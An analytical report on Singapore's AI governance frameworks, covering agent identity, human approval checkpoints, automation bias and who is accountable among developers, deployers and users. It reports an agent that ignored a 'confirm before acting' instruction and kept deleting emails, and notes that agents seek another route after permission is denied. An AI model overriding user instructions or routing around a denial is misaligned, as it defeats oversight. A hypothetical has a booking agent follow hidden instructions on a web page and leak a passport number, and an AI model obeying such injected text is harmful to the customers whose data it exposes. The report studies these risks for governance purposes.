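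Sorting by risk also predates the 2026 framework. Mastercard, one of PDPC's examples in 2020, scored its proposed AI projects, referred high-risk ones to a governance council and let low-risk ones proceed without the council's review. Dayos sorts the types of work that one system does rather than whole projects. This suits agents better because the same agent may be able to reset a password and change a security setting, and a single rating would be too strict for the first task or too lax for the second.

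The evidence for the results is thin. It comes from Dayos, which sells the platform on which it built the agent. Dayos says it retired the old software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licensing costs. The case study does not include the agent's error rate, the audit findings or the number of actions that staff had to reverse. It is a useful illustration of how to design tiers, but it does not show that these tiers kept the company safe.

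Dayos's choices for Tier 1 are also open to question. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but revoking someone's access does not undo what that person has already read. The user's confirmation is a weak check, because the person confirming is usually the one who wanted the access. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so it might mistake a risky request for a routine one. The audits could reveal this, but only after the agent had acted.

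Bank of Singapore, the private banking subsidiary of OCBC, took a more cautious approach with the agents that draft its memos on customers' wealth. The agents work from documents such as tax submissions, property records and dividend statements. The bank does not let them make decisions, and it gives each one a narrow task. Staff check the agents' assessment of the documents, then validate and approve the memo.

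These limits stop the agents from accepting or rejecting a customer, but they cannot stop a draft from omitting a suspicious source of income. The bank relies on its reviewers to catch such omissions, and it has not published figures on how often they find mistakes. The bank says it wants more consistent analysis and less manual work, but the more work it saves by trusting the drafts, the less independent the review will be.

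MSD, the pharmaceutical company, assigns agents to its five levels of autonomy based on factors such as their permissions, their access to data and the degree of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may also need testing and a review of how they fit into the company's systems. MSD is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels until that software is in place.

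MSD also provides an example of how to handle agents from outside vendors, which many business software products now include. Each vendor may have tested its agent within its own product, but not the actions the agent could take across a customer's other systems. By default, MSD confines these agents to the products they came with. The company gives up some automation so that it doesn't have to rely on testing that may not have happened.

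### Agent identity and permissions

A company can limit an agent's access only if its systems can identify the agent. Employees' accounts determine what they may open and record what they did. If an agent uses an employee's account, the record shows the same name for both, and an investigator may not be able to tell which of them deleted a file. In 2020, PDPC asked organisations to allocate responsibility for AI to suitable staff or departments. In its 2026 framework, IMDA goes further and recommends giving each agent its own identity.

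An agent's identity should be unique, and other systems should be able to verify it cryptographically, which makes the agent hard to impersonate. The company should link the identity to whoever is accountable for the agent and record whether the agent acts independently, for a particular user, or in some other capacity. Version 1.5 also calls for a central system that issues and tracks all agent identities and their permissions. Staff can use it to spot anomalies and remove agents the company no longer needs, which helps prevent agent sprawl.

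For accountability, IMDA allows companies to link an agent to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent cannot be disciplined or sued, so a company that chooses this option should make sure the chain of accountability ends with a person. For the same reason, linking the agent to a department is only a partial solution unless someone in it is clearly responsible for the agent.

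IMDA says an agent's authority should be narrow and last only for a set time or session. The agent should not be able to pass that authority on, and there should be a defined way to request more. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Without this rule, an employee who cannot open the payroll files could ask an agent to read them out.

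The user's authority is the upper limit on the agent's, but that limit is often much too high. A system administrator may be able to delete every database in the company, but an agent that helps the administrator write reports doesn't need that power. The company also has to apply least privilege, giving the agent only the permissions its task requires.

IMDA admits that current technology cannot fully support these recommendations. Most authorisation systems grant fixed permissions in advance, but an agent may need different permissions as its task and the level of risk change. A company that sets permissions only once must either grant everything the agent might need, which violates the principle of least privilege, or accept that the agent will sometimes be unable to finish its task.

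Authentication systems also tend to assume a single user. If a manager and an intern on the same team share an agent and both ask it about the same budget, the agent needs to apply different permissions to each request and avoid giving the intern something it remembers from its exchange with the manager. Existing systems also have difficulty representing a chain of delegation. When an agent creates sub-agents to share its work, they need some authority to act, but IMDA's general rule is that authority should not be transferable.

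Companies are working on solutions. Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud offer identity systems for agents within an organisation, and the Model Context Protocol now includes OAuth 2.1, an established standard for granting software limited access to an account. In the meantime, IMDA presents its recommendations as good practice. These are easiest to follow when one company controls both the agent and the systems it uses.

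### The November 2026 debate on a registry for agents

A company's internal register doesn't help a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent. On 4 November 2026, the MP Tin Pei Ling raised this problem in Parliament and proposed a national digital identity infrastructure for agents, with a registry that different parties could use to verify who an agent is and what it has authority to do. According to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), she argued that people could no longer treat agents as machines that humans operate, because agents act on people's behalf and need to be identifiable and accountable.

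Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at MDDI, replied that the government supported the proposal's aims. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that she tied trust in agents to three questions, about an agent's identity, the extent of its authority and where accountability for it lies. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," she said. Her questions closely match IMDA's guidance on identity and permissions, but she applied them to agents that move between organisations.

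Lau described several projects already under way:

- The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, is developing Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime with financial institutions and AI companies. The system should verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keep records for auditors.
- IMDA is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to find out whether the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could also identify agents.
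- GovTech is building an internal registry of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them.

The government will work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess whether shared infrastructure such as a national registry is eventually necessary, but Lau did not commit it to creating one. One reason to wait is that the technical standards are still changing, and an early registry might commit Singapore to a standard that other countries do not adopt. AsiaOne notes that China, the United States and Estonia are also exploring trusted identities for agents.

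A good registry could confirm that an agent belongs to a certain customer and has permission to spend S$500, but the agent might still order the wrong goods or buy from a fraudulent listing, so the customer would need a spending limit even with a registry. Waiting is also risky, because banks, internet companies and public agencies are each developing their own way to identify agents. If these systems cannot recognise one another's agents, they could become the "walled gardens" that Lau said the government wants to avoid.

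## Human oversight of automated decisions and agents

In the 2020 framework, PDPC asked organisations to choose how involved a person should be in a decision. In the agentic framework, IMDA asks deployers to choose the points in a task where an agent must stop and wait for a person. These checkpoints suit agents better, but they work only if the person judges each request properly, and recent experiments suggest people often do not.

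### The three arrangements of 2020

PDPC described three arrangements:

- **Human-in-the-loop.** The AI only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person gives the command to proceed. In PDPC's example, a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final decision. The system has to give the doctor enough information to decide, such as the factors it used and their weights.
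- **Human-over-the-loop**, which PDPC also calls human-on-the-loop. A person supervises the system, can adjust it while it runs, and can take over if something unexpected happens. The example is a satellite navigation system that offers several routes and lets the driver change the settings during the trip.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop.** The system carries out decisions without oversight, and nobody can override it. PDPC's examples are product recommendations and an airline's scheduling software.

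The navigation example is a poor fit because the driver picks the route and steers. Supervising a system that acts by itself is harder, since the supervisor first has to notice that something is wrong. PDPC also combined two roles that other writers separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person "on the loop" who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The distinction matters for agents because a person who only reviews performance, for example by reading a monthly error report, cannot stop a payment before it is made.

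Organisations were to choose an arrangement using PDPC's risk matrix and the other factors in its footnote. Suade Labs, one of PDPC's examples, sells regulatory reporting software to financial institutions. It chose human-in-the-loop because users need expert knowledge to interpret the results and because breaking a regulation is costly. It chose human-over-the-loop for tuning the model because some clients would rather have false alarms and others would rather miss a few items. So one product could have two arrangements even in 2020, but Suade applied them to separate activities, not to steps within one task.

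### The criticism of "full control"

Under PDPC's definition of human-out-of-the-loop, the AI system "has full control without the option of human override". Osmond and Jego (2026) object in *Mind the Gap* that software never has control in the sense of deliberating about what to do. They argue that an agent is autonomous when no person has to confirm the model's output before the surrounding software acts on it. Developers decide which tools that software can use, and Osmond and Jego believe the phrase "full control" draws regulators' attention away from those decisions.

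Osmond and Jego dated their paper 31 March 2026, two months after IMDA released Version 1.0 of the agentic framework, but they discuss only the 2020 framework and do not list the agentic one in their bibliography. They state that Singapore's framework does not define agentic AI, which is correct for the 2020 document but out of date for the series. In the agentic framework, IMDA describes what an agent is and concentrates on tools, permissions and access controls, which is close to what Osmond and Jego recommend.

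The criticism of the 2020 wording is fair but minor, because PDPC probably meant only that nobody could intervene. A related objection applies to IMDA's newer framework, which treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The critics reject the idea that autonomy comes in levels, because an agent that repeatedly acts and observes the result has a different structure from a model that makes one prediction. The two views are compatible, however, because a system with that structure can still pause for approval at every step, at some steps or at none.

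### Checkpoints within a task

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's file, drafts an email and pays an invoice. If the company keeps a person in the loop throughout, that person has to approve even the reading of the file. If it leaves people out of the loop, nobody checks the payment. IMDA instead recommends checkpoints, which are defined points in an agent's work at which it must stop for human approval. Both versions of the agentic framework have the same four triggers:

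| Trigger | IMDA's examples |
|---|---|
| High-stakes actions | Editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, doing something that may create legal liability |
| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments |
| Atypical behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median |
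| User-defined limits | Making a purchase above an amount the user has set |

A deployer can list most high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance. Atypical behaviour is harder to flag, because software first has to recognise what is normal. A company that applied the irreversible category literally would also have to approve every reply from a customer service agent, since replies can't be unsent. It would have to combine the triggers, for example by requiring approval only for messages that promise money.

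A checkpoint must also be enforced. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. In its OpenClaw case study, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, rather than prompts.

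IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and clear rather than long logs. A person can approve or reject a routine action, such as opening a database, but letting them edit may be more useful when an agent proposes a plan with several steps. Version 1.5 adds that requests should make the risk clear, and that companies can require written reasons before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. Some commercial products already offer more than a yes-or-no choice. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask the user to confirm an action or hand back control so the user can change the details.

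IMDA recommends automated monitoring alongside these approvals. Software can raise an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access or repeatedly fails to call a tool, and other agents can look for unusual sequences of steps. Monitoring covers actions that no person approves and can also detect the atypical behaviour that triggers a checkpoint.

### The argument for selective approval

IMDA's case for checkpoints has three premises and a conclusion:

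1. People must remain accountable for what agents do.
2. Accountability is meaningful only if people really oversee the agents.
3. Continuous oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale.
4. Organisations should therefore keep human approval for selected actions.

The second premise depends on what accountability means. A company can answer for an agent's mistake afterwards, for example by compensating the customer, even if nobody was overseeing the agent. But it needs some control over the agent to prevent the mistake, and IMDA wants companies to prevent mistakes as well as answer for them.

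The refund agent illustrates the third premise. If an employee needs two minutes to check each of the agent's 2,000 daily requests, the checks take about 67 hours a day, more than eight people can do in eight-hour shifts. If only 100 requests are large enough to need approval, the checks take about 3.3 hours.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the employee really judges those 100 requests. If the agent is wrong about large refunds as often as it is about the rest, 0.5% of the time, the employee would see one wrong refund every two days among 199 correct ones, and could easily stop looking closely.

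### Evidence on whether reviewers judge

Some evidence on how well people vet agents' actions comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. In August 2026 it announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would by default use "auto mode", in which software checks each action instead of asking the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and were at one point asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

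The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a real system. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious.

In Yan's experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant that handled everyday tasks, taking 18 actions in a day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these overreaching requests (96 of 238). Thirty of the 34 allowed an airport call to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, the group allowed about 32%. Twelve let the assistant read private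 messages, and twelve let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Participants still reported feeling highly in control.

IMDA's approach assumes that people review more carefully when they receive fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer will read each of five requests but may approve a malicious action buried among hundreds. The paper models the effect of fatigue but does not test it on people. In Yan's experiment, a second group had software that handled the routine actions and asked about only ten, but they approved 46.1% of the overreach, no better than the first group. A session of 18 actions is probably too short to tire anyone, so this result does not refute the model, but it does suggest that reducing the number of requests is not enough.

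A third group in the experiment set their own rules in advance, much as IMDA's user-defined trigger allows. For each kind of action, they could let the assistant act freely, make it ask first or forbid the action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved about two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take a certain action, but in 24 of them the participant later approved it. Yan could not establish why, and the simulation had no real consequences.

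*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files in actual use and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions proceed automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests.

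However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used online participants with no stake in the outcome. An experienced employee who faces the consequences may therefore review more carefully than the people in Anthropic's and Yan's experiments.

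But that employee's skills may also decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An employee who only approves an agent's refunds gets less practice at working out refunds, and so becomes worse at spotting a wrong one. Their position paper draws on decades of research into automation, but the evidence for AI agents in particular is newer and more limited.

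### How Version 1.5 responds

IMDA warned about automation bias in Version 1.0, but its advice on checking the reviewers was a single line that told organisations to audit human oversight regularly. In Version 1.5, it added specific measures:

- **Override rate.** This is how often people reject or change an agent's actions. A low rate may mean that they are approving requests without judging them.
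- **Response time.** A short one may indicate automation bias or fatigue.
- **Outliers.** The company looks for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.
- **Domain expertise.** Reviewers need to understand the work. Someone who builds software by describing it to an AI may be unable to judge the code.
- **Denial by default.** The system refuses an action if the reviewer is unreachable or if no approval policy covers it.

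The override rate is hard to interpret because a low rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. With the refund agent, a perfect reviewer would reject one request in 200 and a careless one would reject none, so their records would look very similar on most days. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for permission. Anthropic suspects that many are clicking by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. This somewhat supports IMDA's advice to let people review and edit plans, although users may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

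A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may perform poorly or the reviewer may distrust good advice. To distinguish the two, a company has to know which actions were wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a more precise measure, which counts the cases where a person abandons a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. A deployer could do something similar by planting known errors among the requests, much as Anthropic did, or by having a second person re-examine a sample of approvals. IMDA does not suggest planting errors, but doing so would make the override rate much more informative.

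The other two indicators have similar problems. An expert who has seen many such cases may respond quickly, and a slow response may only mean that the reviewer was away. Looking for outliers works only if most reviewers are careful, because when nearly everyone approves everything, the careful reviewer is the outlier.

Domain expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these figures do not apply directly to more reliable systems.

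The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. A company that required written reasons only for rejections would therefore encourage approvals. IMDA avoids this by suggesting written reasons for both approvals and rejections.

Denial by default helps when a reviewer is absent, but not when a reviewer is inattentive. It also makes customers with valid claims wait until someone returns. A refusal may not stop the agent, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies permission. Blocking one payment tool is of little use if the agent can reach another, so the refusal should cover every route to the same result.

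Mitchell and colleagues go further than IMDA on reviewers' working conditions, recommending that people rotate through the role and be trained to recognise their own fatigue. IMDA recommends training on how agents fail but does not recommend rotation, which would be easy to add for a company with several qualified reviewers.

### Tencent's permission levels

Tencent's engineers use CodeBuddy to plan, write, test and release software. By default, the approval that CodeBuddy needs depends on the type of action:

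| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading files and listing directories | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, which lasts for the session |
| Running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system | Approval, which then stands permanently for that project or command |
| Making network requests | Approval |
| Using outside tools through MCP | "Allow", "ask" and "deny" rules, with a trust check for each new server |

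Permanent approval for shell commands is a surprising choice, because a shell command can do almost anything, including edit files. People also tend to grant such permissions broadly. Anthropic found that nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command. As a safeguard, Tencent uses software that checks for suspicious commands and prompts the developer again, even if the developer has already approved the pattern. For instance, if a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval.

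Users and organisations can also set a default level for each project. A prototype with no access to live systems may allow routine edits without approval, while a project that contains passwords or customer data should be stricter. When Singapore's GovTech introduced coding agents, it also reduced the burden on approvers by letting users run the agents in a sandbox, where they can carry out some commands without constantly asking for approval. This is safer than permanent approval because the sandbox limits the damage from a bad command even if nobody notices it.

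CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. In Tencent's example, the explanation states that a command will back up and compress a database without changing the original. This addresses the problem of approval requests that show only a command, but the explanation is in the first person and seems to come from the agent itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work by Google DeepMind researchers, who expect attackers to exploit automation bias with summaries that look harmless. An explanation from separate software would be harder to manipulate. Tencent's case study has no figures on how often developers reject a request or approve a harmful one.

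### X0PA's recruitment checkpoints

X0PA sells recruitment software with agents that score and rank applicants. Recruiters and hiring managers can override the agents' recommendations, and they make the decisions at key stages such as shortlisting and final selection, which are high-stakes checkpoints in IMDA's terms. To help people judge the recommendations, X0PA shows matching scores and the reasons for each ranking. It also trains users to recognise the agents' likely mistakes, such as misreading an unusual career path or assessing a candidate less reliably when there is little data.

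The training is probably the more useful of the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A score can also influence people before they have formed their own judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. X0PA could reduce this effect by asking recruiters to assess some candidates before seeing the scores.

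The position of the checkpoint also matters. A recruiter with 300 applications may read only the 30 that the agent ranks highest and never see a good candidate ranked 200th. To catch such mistakes, the recruiter would also need to check a sample of low-ranked applications. X0PA can use recruiters' feedback to refine its system, so if recruiters accept most rankings without careful review, their feedback may reinforce the system's mistakes.

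## How responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users

Accountability means having to answer for an outcome, which includes explaining what happened and putting it right. Oversight means watching a system and stepping in. If a recruiter approves a bad ranking from X0PA's software and a good candidate loses out, the recruiter has failed at oversight, but the candidate will probably complain to the employer. Legal liability is narrower than accountability because it exists only where the law would require someone to pay damages or a penalty. For example, a shop may have to apologise for an AI agent's rude email without owing anyone money.

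The 2020 framework's guidance on accountability concentrates on roles inside the organisation that uses AI, while the 2024 framework's concentrates on the companies that develop and supply it. IMDA's 2026 framework covers a longer chain of responsible parties, with the deployer at the centre.

### From internal roles to shared responsibility

In 2020, PDPC described three parties: AI solution providers, the organisations that use their systems, and individuals, who are those organisations' customers. Nearly all its advice was for the organisations using AI. It advised them to assign each stage of AI deployment to suitable staff or departments, train those people and, if necessary, set up a body to coordinate them. The duties include managing risk, deciding how much humans are involved in decisions, maintaining the model and reviewing what the organisation tells the public. PDPC also recommended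 a proper handover when key staff leave, so that their duties are not left unassigned.

One of its examples is CUJO AI, which makes network security software. A board of three senior technical staff approves each AI deployment, and a steering group checks that the models are robust before release. The chief technology officer sits on both bodies, so the second check is not fully independent of the first.

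PDPC expressly left out legal liability, which it considered a large enough subject to study separately. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA addressed it in 2024, dividing accountability into what companies should agree on beforehand and what should happen after something goes wrong.

Before any harm occurs, responsibility for protecting end users should fall on whoever has enough control to do so. Cloud computing already divides responsibility this way, with the provider securing the infrastructure and the customer securing the applications it runs there. The division would vary with the type of AI model. A company that downloads a model and runs it independently has more control than one that pays to use a model on the developer's servers. The company downloading the model should at least use a reputable source to avoid a tampered copy. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA wanted model developers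 to lead the work of dividing responsibility, and admitted that the details "will need to be worked out gradually".

For cases that no agreement covers, they suggested several safety nets:

- **Indemnity.** Some developers, including Adobe, Google and OpenAI, already promised to cover certain claims against their customers, such as copyright claims.
- **Updated liability law.** They cited a proposed European directive on AI liability and a revised one on product liability, both meant to make it easier for people to prove that a product harmed them. The second has since become law.
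- **No-fault insurance.** This pays for a loss regardless of who caused it, as some American motor insurance does. They said the idea needed further study.

### The agentic value chain

IMDA states in its 2026 guidance that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It gives three reasons why this is hard in practice. First, an agent's actions emerge as it works rather than following fixed logic, so nobody can assign responsibility for each one to an employee in advance. Second, several companies may have contributed to the agent, and each can blame another. Third, automation bias is a greater concern as agents grow more capable.

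The parties in the three frameworks correspond roughly as follows:

| Role | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 (Version 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | AI solution provider | Model developer | Model developer |
| Provides the platform | Not separate | Cloud service provider | Platform provider |
| Supplies tools for the agent | Not separate | Not separate | Tooling provider |
| Builds the application | AI solution provider | Application deployer | System provider or app developer |
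| Puts it to use | Organisation | Application deployer | Deployer |
| Uses it | Individual | End user | End user |

The 2024 framework uses one term for companies that build an application and companies that offer it to users, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. IMDA's agentic framework separates the two roles, and Version 1.5 also separates platform providers from system providers, though it defines neither term. A platform provider presumably supplies the environment in which agents run, such as Microsoft's managed service for deploying them, while a system provider builds a particular agent. The distinction is useful after a failure because the system provider may have written the faulty instruction and the platform provider may hold the log of what the agent did with it.

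One company can fill several roles. Dayos, for example, is the platform provider, system provider and deployer of its ticketing agent, so the only other company that might be responsible for a bad ticket is the developer of the underlying model.

### Four groups inside the deployer

IMDA illustrates how a deployer might divide the work internally:

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| **Key decision makers**, such as board members and department heads | Set the goals for using agents, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the process for escalating problems |
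| **Product teams**, such as product managers and engineers | Design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it responsibly |
| **Cybersecurity teams** | Set baseline security measures, look for ways to attack the agent and test its defences regularly |
| **Users**, meaning anyone who relies on the agent's output at work | Use the agent responsibly, attend training, follow policy and report faults promptly |

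The 2026 duties are more specific than those of 2020, particularly on security. PDPC's list mostly concerned the quality of a model and its data, and didn't include a separate role for defending the system. IMDA also gave duties to ordinary employees, whereas PDPC had mainly asked organisations to train them.

The four groups omit some important roles. None of them is responsible for buying agents or negotiating with vendors, although IMDA gives a good deal of advice on both. They also don't separately include the person who approves an agent's actions at a checkpoint. That person might be a user, but a user who wants the task finished has a reason to approve them. IMDA says that organisations differ and presents the groups only as an illustration, so a deployer can add these roles.

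### PwC Singapore's report-drafting agents

PwC Singapore, part of the international accounting and consulting network, uses three agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports. A user chooses the sections, and the agents gather material and write a draft in seconds. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, PwC divides responsibility among four parties:

- **The use case owner** confirms that the application serves a real business need, and is accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it.
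- **The Technology Risk Management Team** advises on risk, security and regulatory requirements, including which tools and data the agents may use.
- **The AI Factory**, PwC's development team, builds and maintains the application. It also watches for changes to the underlying models, so that users don't have to.
- **End users and subject specialists** check the draft for accuracy and completeness, and approve it before anyone relies on it.

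The use case owner is the best feature of this arrangement because it gives everyone else a person to ask about each application. IMDA's four groups include no equivalent role. Board members are too remote to know whether one drafting tool is working well, and a product team may judge its own work generously.

Suppose an outdated template causes a draft to misstate a tax rule that changed last month. The reviewer must answer for missing the error and approving the draft, and the owner must answer if reviewers never had enough time to check. But the case study does not make clear who should have updated the template. It says only that PwC maintains the templates, and none of the four roles expressly includes that job. A deployer could find such gaps by listing everything the agent depends on, including its templates and data sources, and naming the person responsible for each.

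PwC's example is also a fairly easy case, because the output is a draft for internal use that a person reads before it has any effect. The case study includes no information on how many errors reviewers find or whether PwC has ever had to use this division of responsibility to settle a dispute.

### Contracts and opaque vendors

When outside companies are involved, IMDA advises deployers to state clearly in the contract what each party must do, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, IMDA advises deployers to reconsider whether they can accept the risk.

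A contract is of limited use if the deployer can't see what the agent is doing. IMDA warns that it may be hard to find out what information a vendor's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations and how it stores data. Deployers should therefore ask for disclosures about the agent's capabilities and data handling, and look for features such as narrowly scoped access keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If the vendor can't provide these, the deployer can choose another product, build its own or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

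PDPC gave similar advice in 2020, but it wanted different information, such as the source and quality of the training data, the variables in the model and the steps taken against bias. It also suggested a back-to-back arrangement, in which the vendor must give the deployer any information the deployer must give its customers. A company that buys a recruitment agent should ask both sets of questions, because IMDA's are better suited to finding out what an agent did and PDPC's to finding out why a model favoured one applicant over another.

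Small companies may struggle to get answers from vendors. A ten-person firm cannot rewrite a large software vendor's standard terms. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IMDA's fallback of restricting the agent is probably the most useful advice for a small firm, because the firm can withhold its customer database from the agent without the vendor's agreement.

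### What users should know

IMDA divides end users into two types. The first type meets an agent that acts for the organisation, such as a customer service agent. These people mainly need information, and the organisation should tell them:

- that they are dealing with an agent, at the moment they meet it and not only in separate documentation;
- what the agent may do and decide;
- how it collects, stores and uses their data;
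- what they are responsible for, such as double-checking its answers;
- which person to contact if it malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision.

Users of the second type work with an agent that acts for them, such as a coding assistant. They need the same information, plus training on how to instruct the agent, when not to use it and how it tends to fail, for example by getting stuck in a loop after an error. They should also have a way to report wrong actions so that the organisation can improve the system.

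Much of the first list comes from the 2020 framework, in which PDPC encouraged companies to disclose their use of AI, for example by telling people that they were talking to a chatbot. But PDPC was more concerned with people who were subject to a decision. It suggested telling them how the decision might affect them and whether it was reversible, explaining the reasons and giving them a way to challenge it. It also asked companies to consider letting people opt out of AI. IMDA kept the human contact but has no equivalent advice on opting out or on explaining decisions to the people they affect. It added information about what the agent may do and, where appropriate, a setting that lets users require approval for some actions.

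Workday, which sells finance and personnel software, shows the difference. It uses a recruiter agent to help screen its own job candidates. Employees get a factsheet on what the agent can and cannot do, which says that it cannot make hiring decisions, and each recommendation comes with reasons and any notable uncertainties. This serves the recruiter well, but the candidate has more at stake and is not the agent's user, and the case study does not mention giving candidates the reasons. PDPC's advice would cover the candidate better, so deployers whose agents judge people should consult the 2020 framework.

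Users can also act as developers. Ant International, a payments company, is trying out a tool that lets employees describe a task in plain language, discuss possible steps with an AI system and confirm a workflow, which the tool then converts into code. An employee who does this both designs and uses the agent. Under IMDA's four groups, that person would need to take on some of the product team's duties, such as testing, and would probably need some of its training too.

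### Lost skills and business continuity

Agents often take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from. IMDA warns in Version 1.5 that employees may lose basic knowledge as a result, and that a company may be unable to carry out a critical process by hand when its agents fail. It recommends identifying the core abilities each job requires and giving people enough training and real work to keep them. In 2020, PDPC wanted staff to understand AI well enough to question it, but did not address the risk that they would forget how to work without it.

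Loss of skills also makes it harder to follow the advice to be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. If nobody at the shop with the refund agent remembers how to assess a refund, the manager will hesitate to switch the agent off, even when it is making expensive mistakes. Keeping a working manual process makes switching it off a realistic option.

Training alone would not be enough for the shop, which may now employ only one person for work that would take more than eight without the agent. IMDA discusses lost skills but not lost capacity. A continuity plan would need to cover both, for example by listing staff who could help and specifying which refunds can wait.

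### A hard case: the leaked passport number

Suppose a travel agency buys an AI booking agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's model. While comparing hotels, the agent opens a review site where an attacker has posted hidden instructions to send the customer's passport number to an outside address, and the agent follows them.

| Party | What the 2026 framework offers |
|---|---|
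| Travel agency | Treat the combination of web access and sensitive data as high risk, limit both, agree security terms with the vendor and insist on logs |
| Agency's employees | Follow the policy on confidential data and report the fault |
| Vendor | Little guidance for it as a seller, though its customers should demand disclosures and security features |
| Model developer | A place in the value chain, but no specific duties |
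| Owner of the review site | No place in the value chain |
| Customer | Information on how the agent uses personal data, and a person to contact |

The customer therefore knows to complain to the agency, which has to answer and cannot refer the customer to the vendor instead. This helps the customer, who may not know that the vendor exists.

The framework doesn't cover what happens after the leak and has no test for deciding who was at fault. The agency gave the agent access to both passports and the open web, the vendor did not stop it from following instructions on a web page, and the developer trained a model that could be manipulated in this way. The 2024 principle of assigning responsibility according to control doesn't determine who was at fault either, because each of the three controlled something that could have prevented the leak.

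Compensation is also left to contracts and the law. If the vendor's contract limits its liability to the annual fee of S$20,000 and the leak costs the agency S$300,000, the agency loses at least S$280,000, even if the vendor was entirely to blame. The indemnities that the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA cited in 2024 might not help, since the example they gave concerned copyright.

The customer would also bear the burden of proving that the number leaked through the agent and not, say, through a hotel, but the agency or its vendor holds the logs. IMDA wants deployers to keep logs that nobody can delete, but does not discuss giving them to an injured customer. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA raised this problem in 2024, when they pointed to European efforts to make harm easier to prove, so the newer framework offers less on this subject than the older one.

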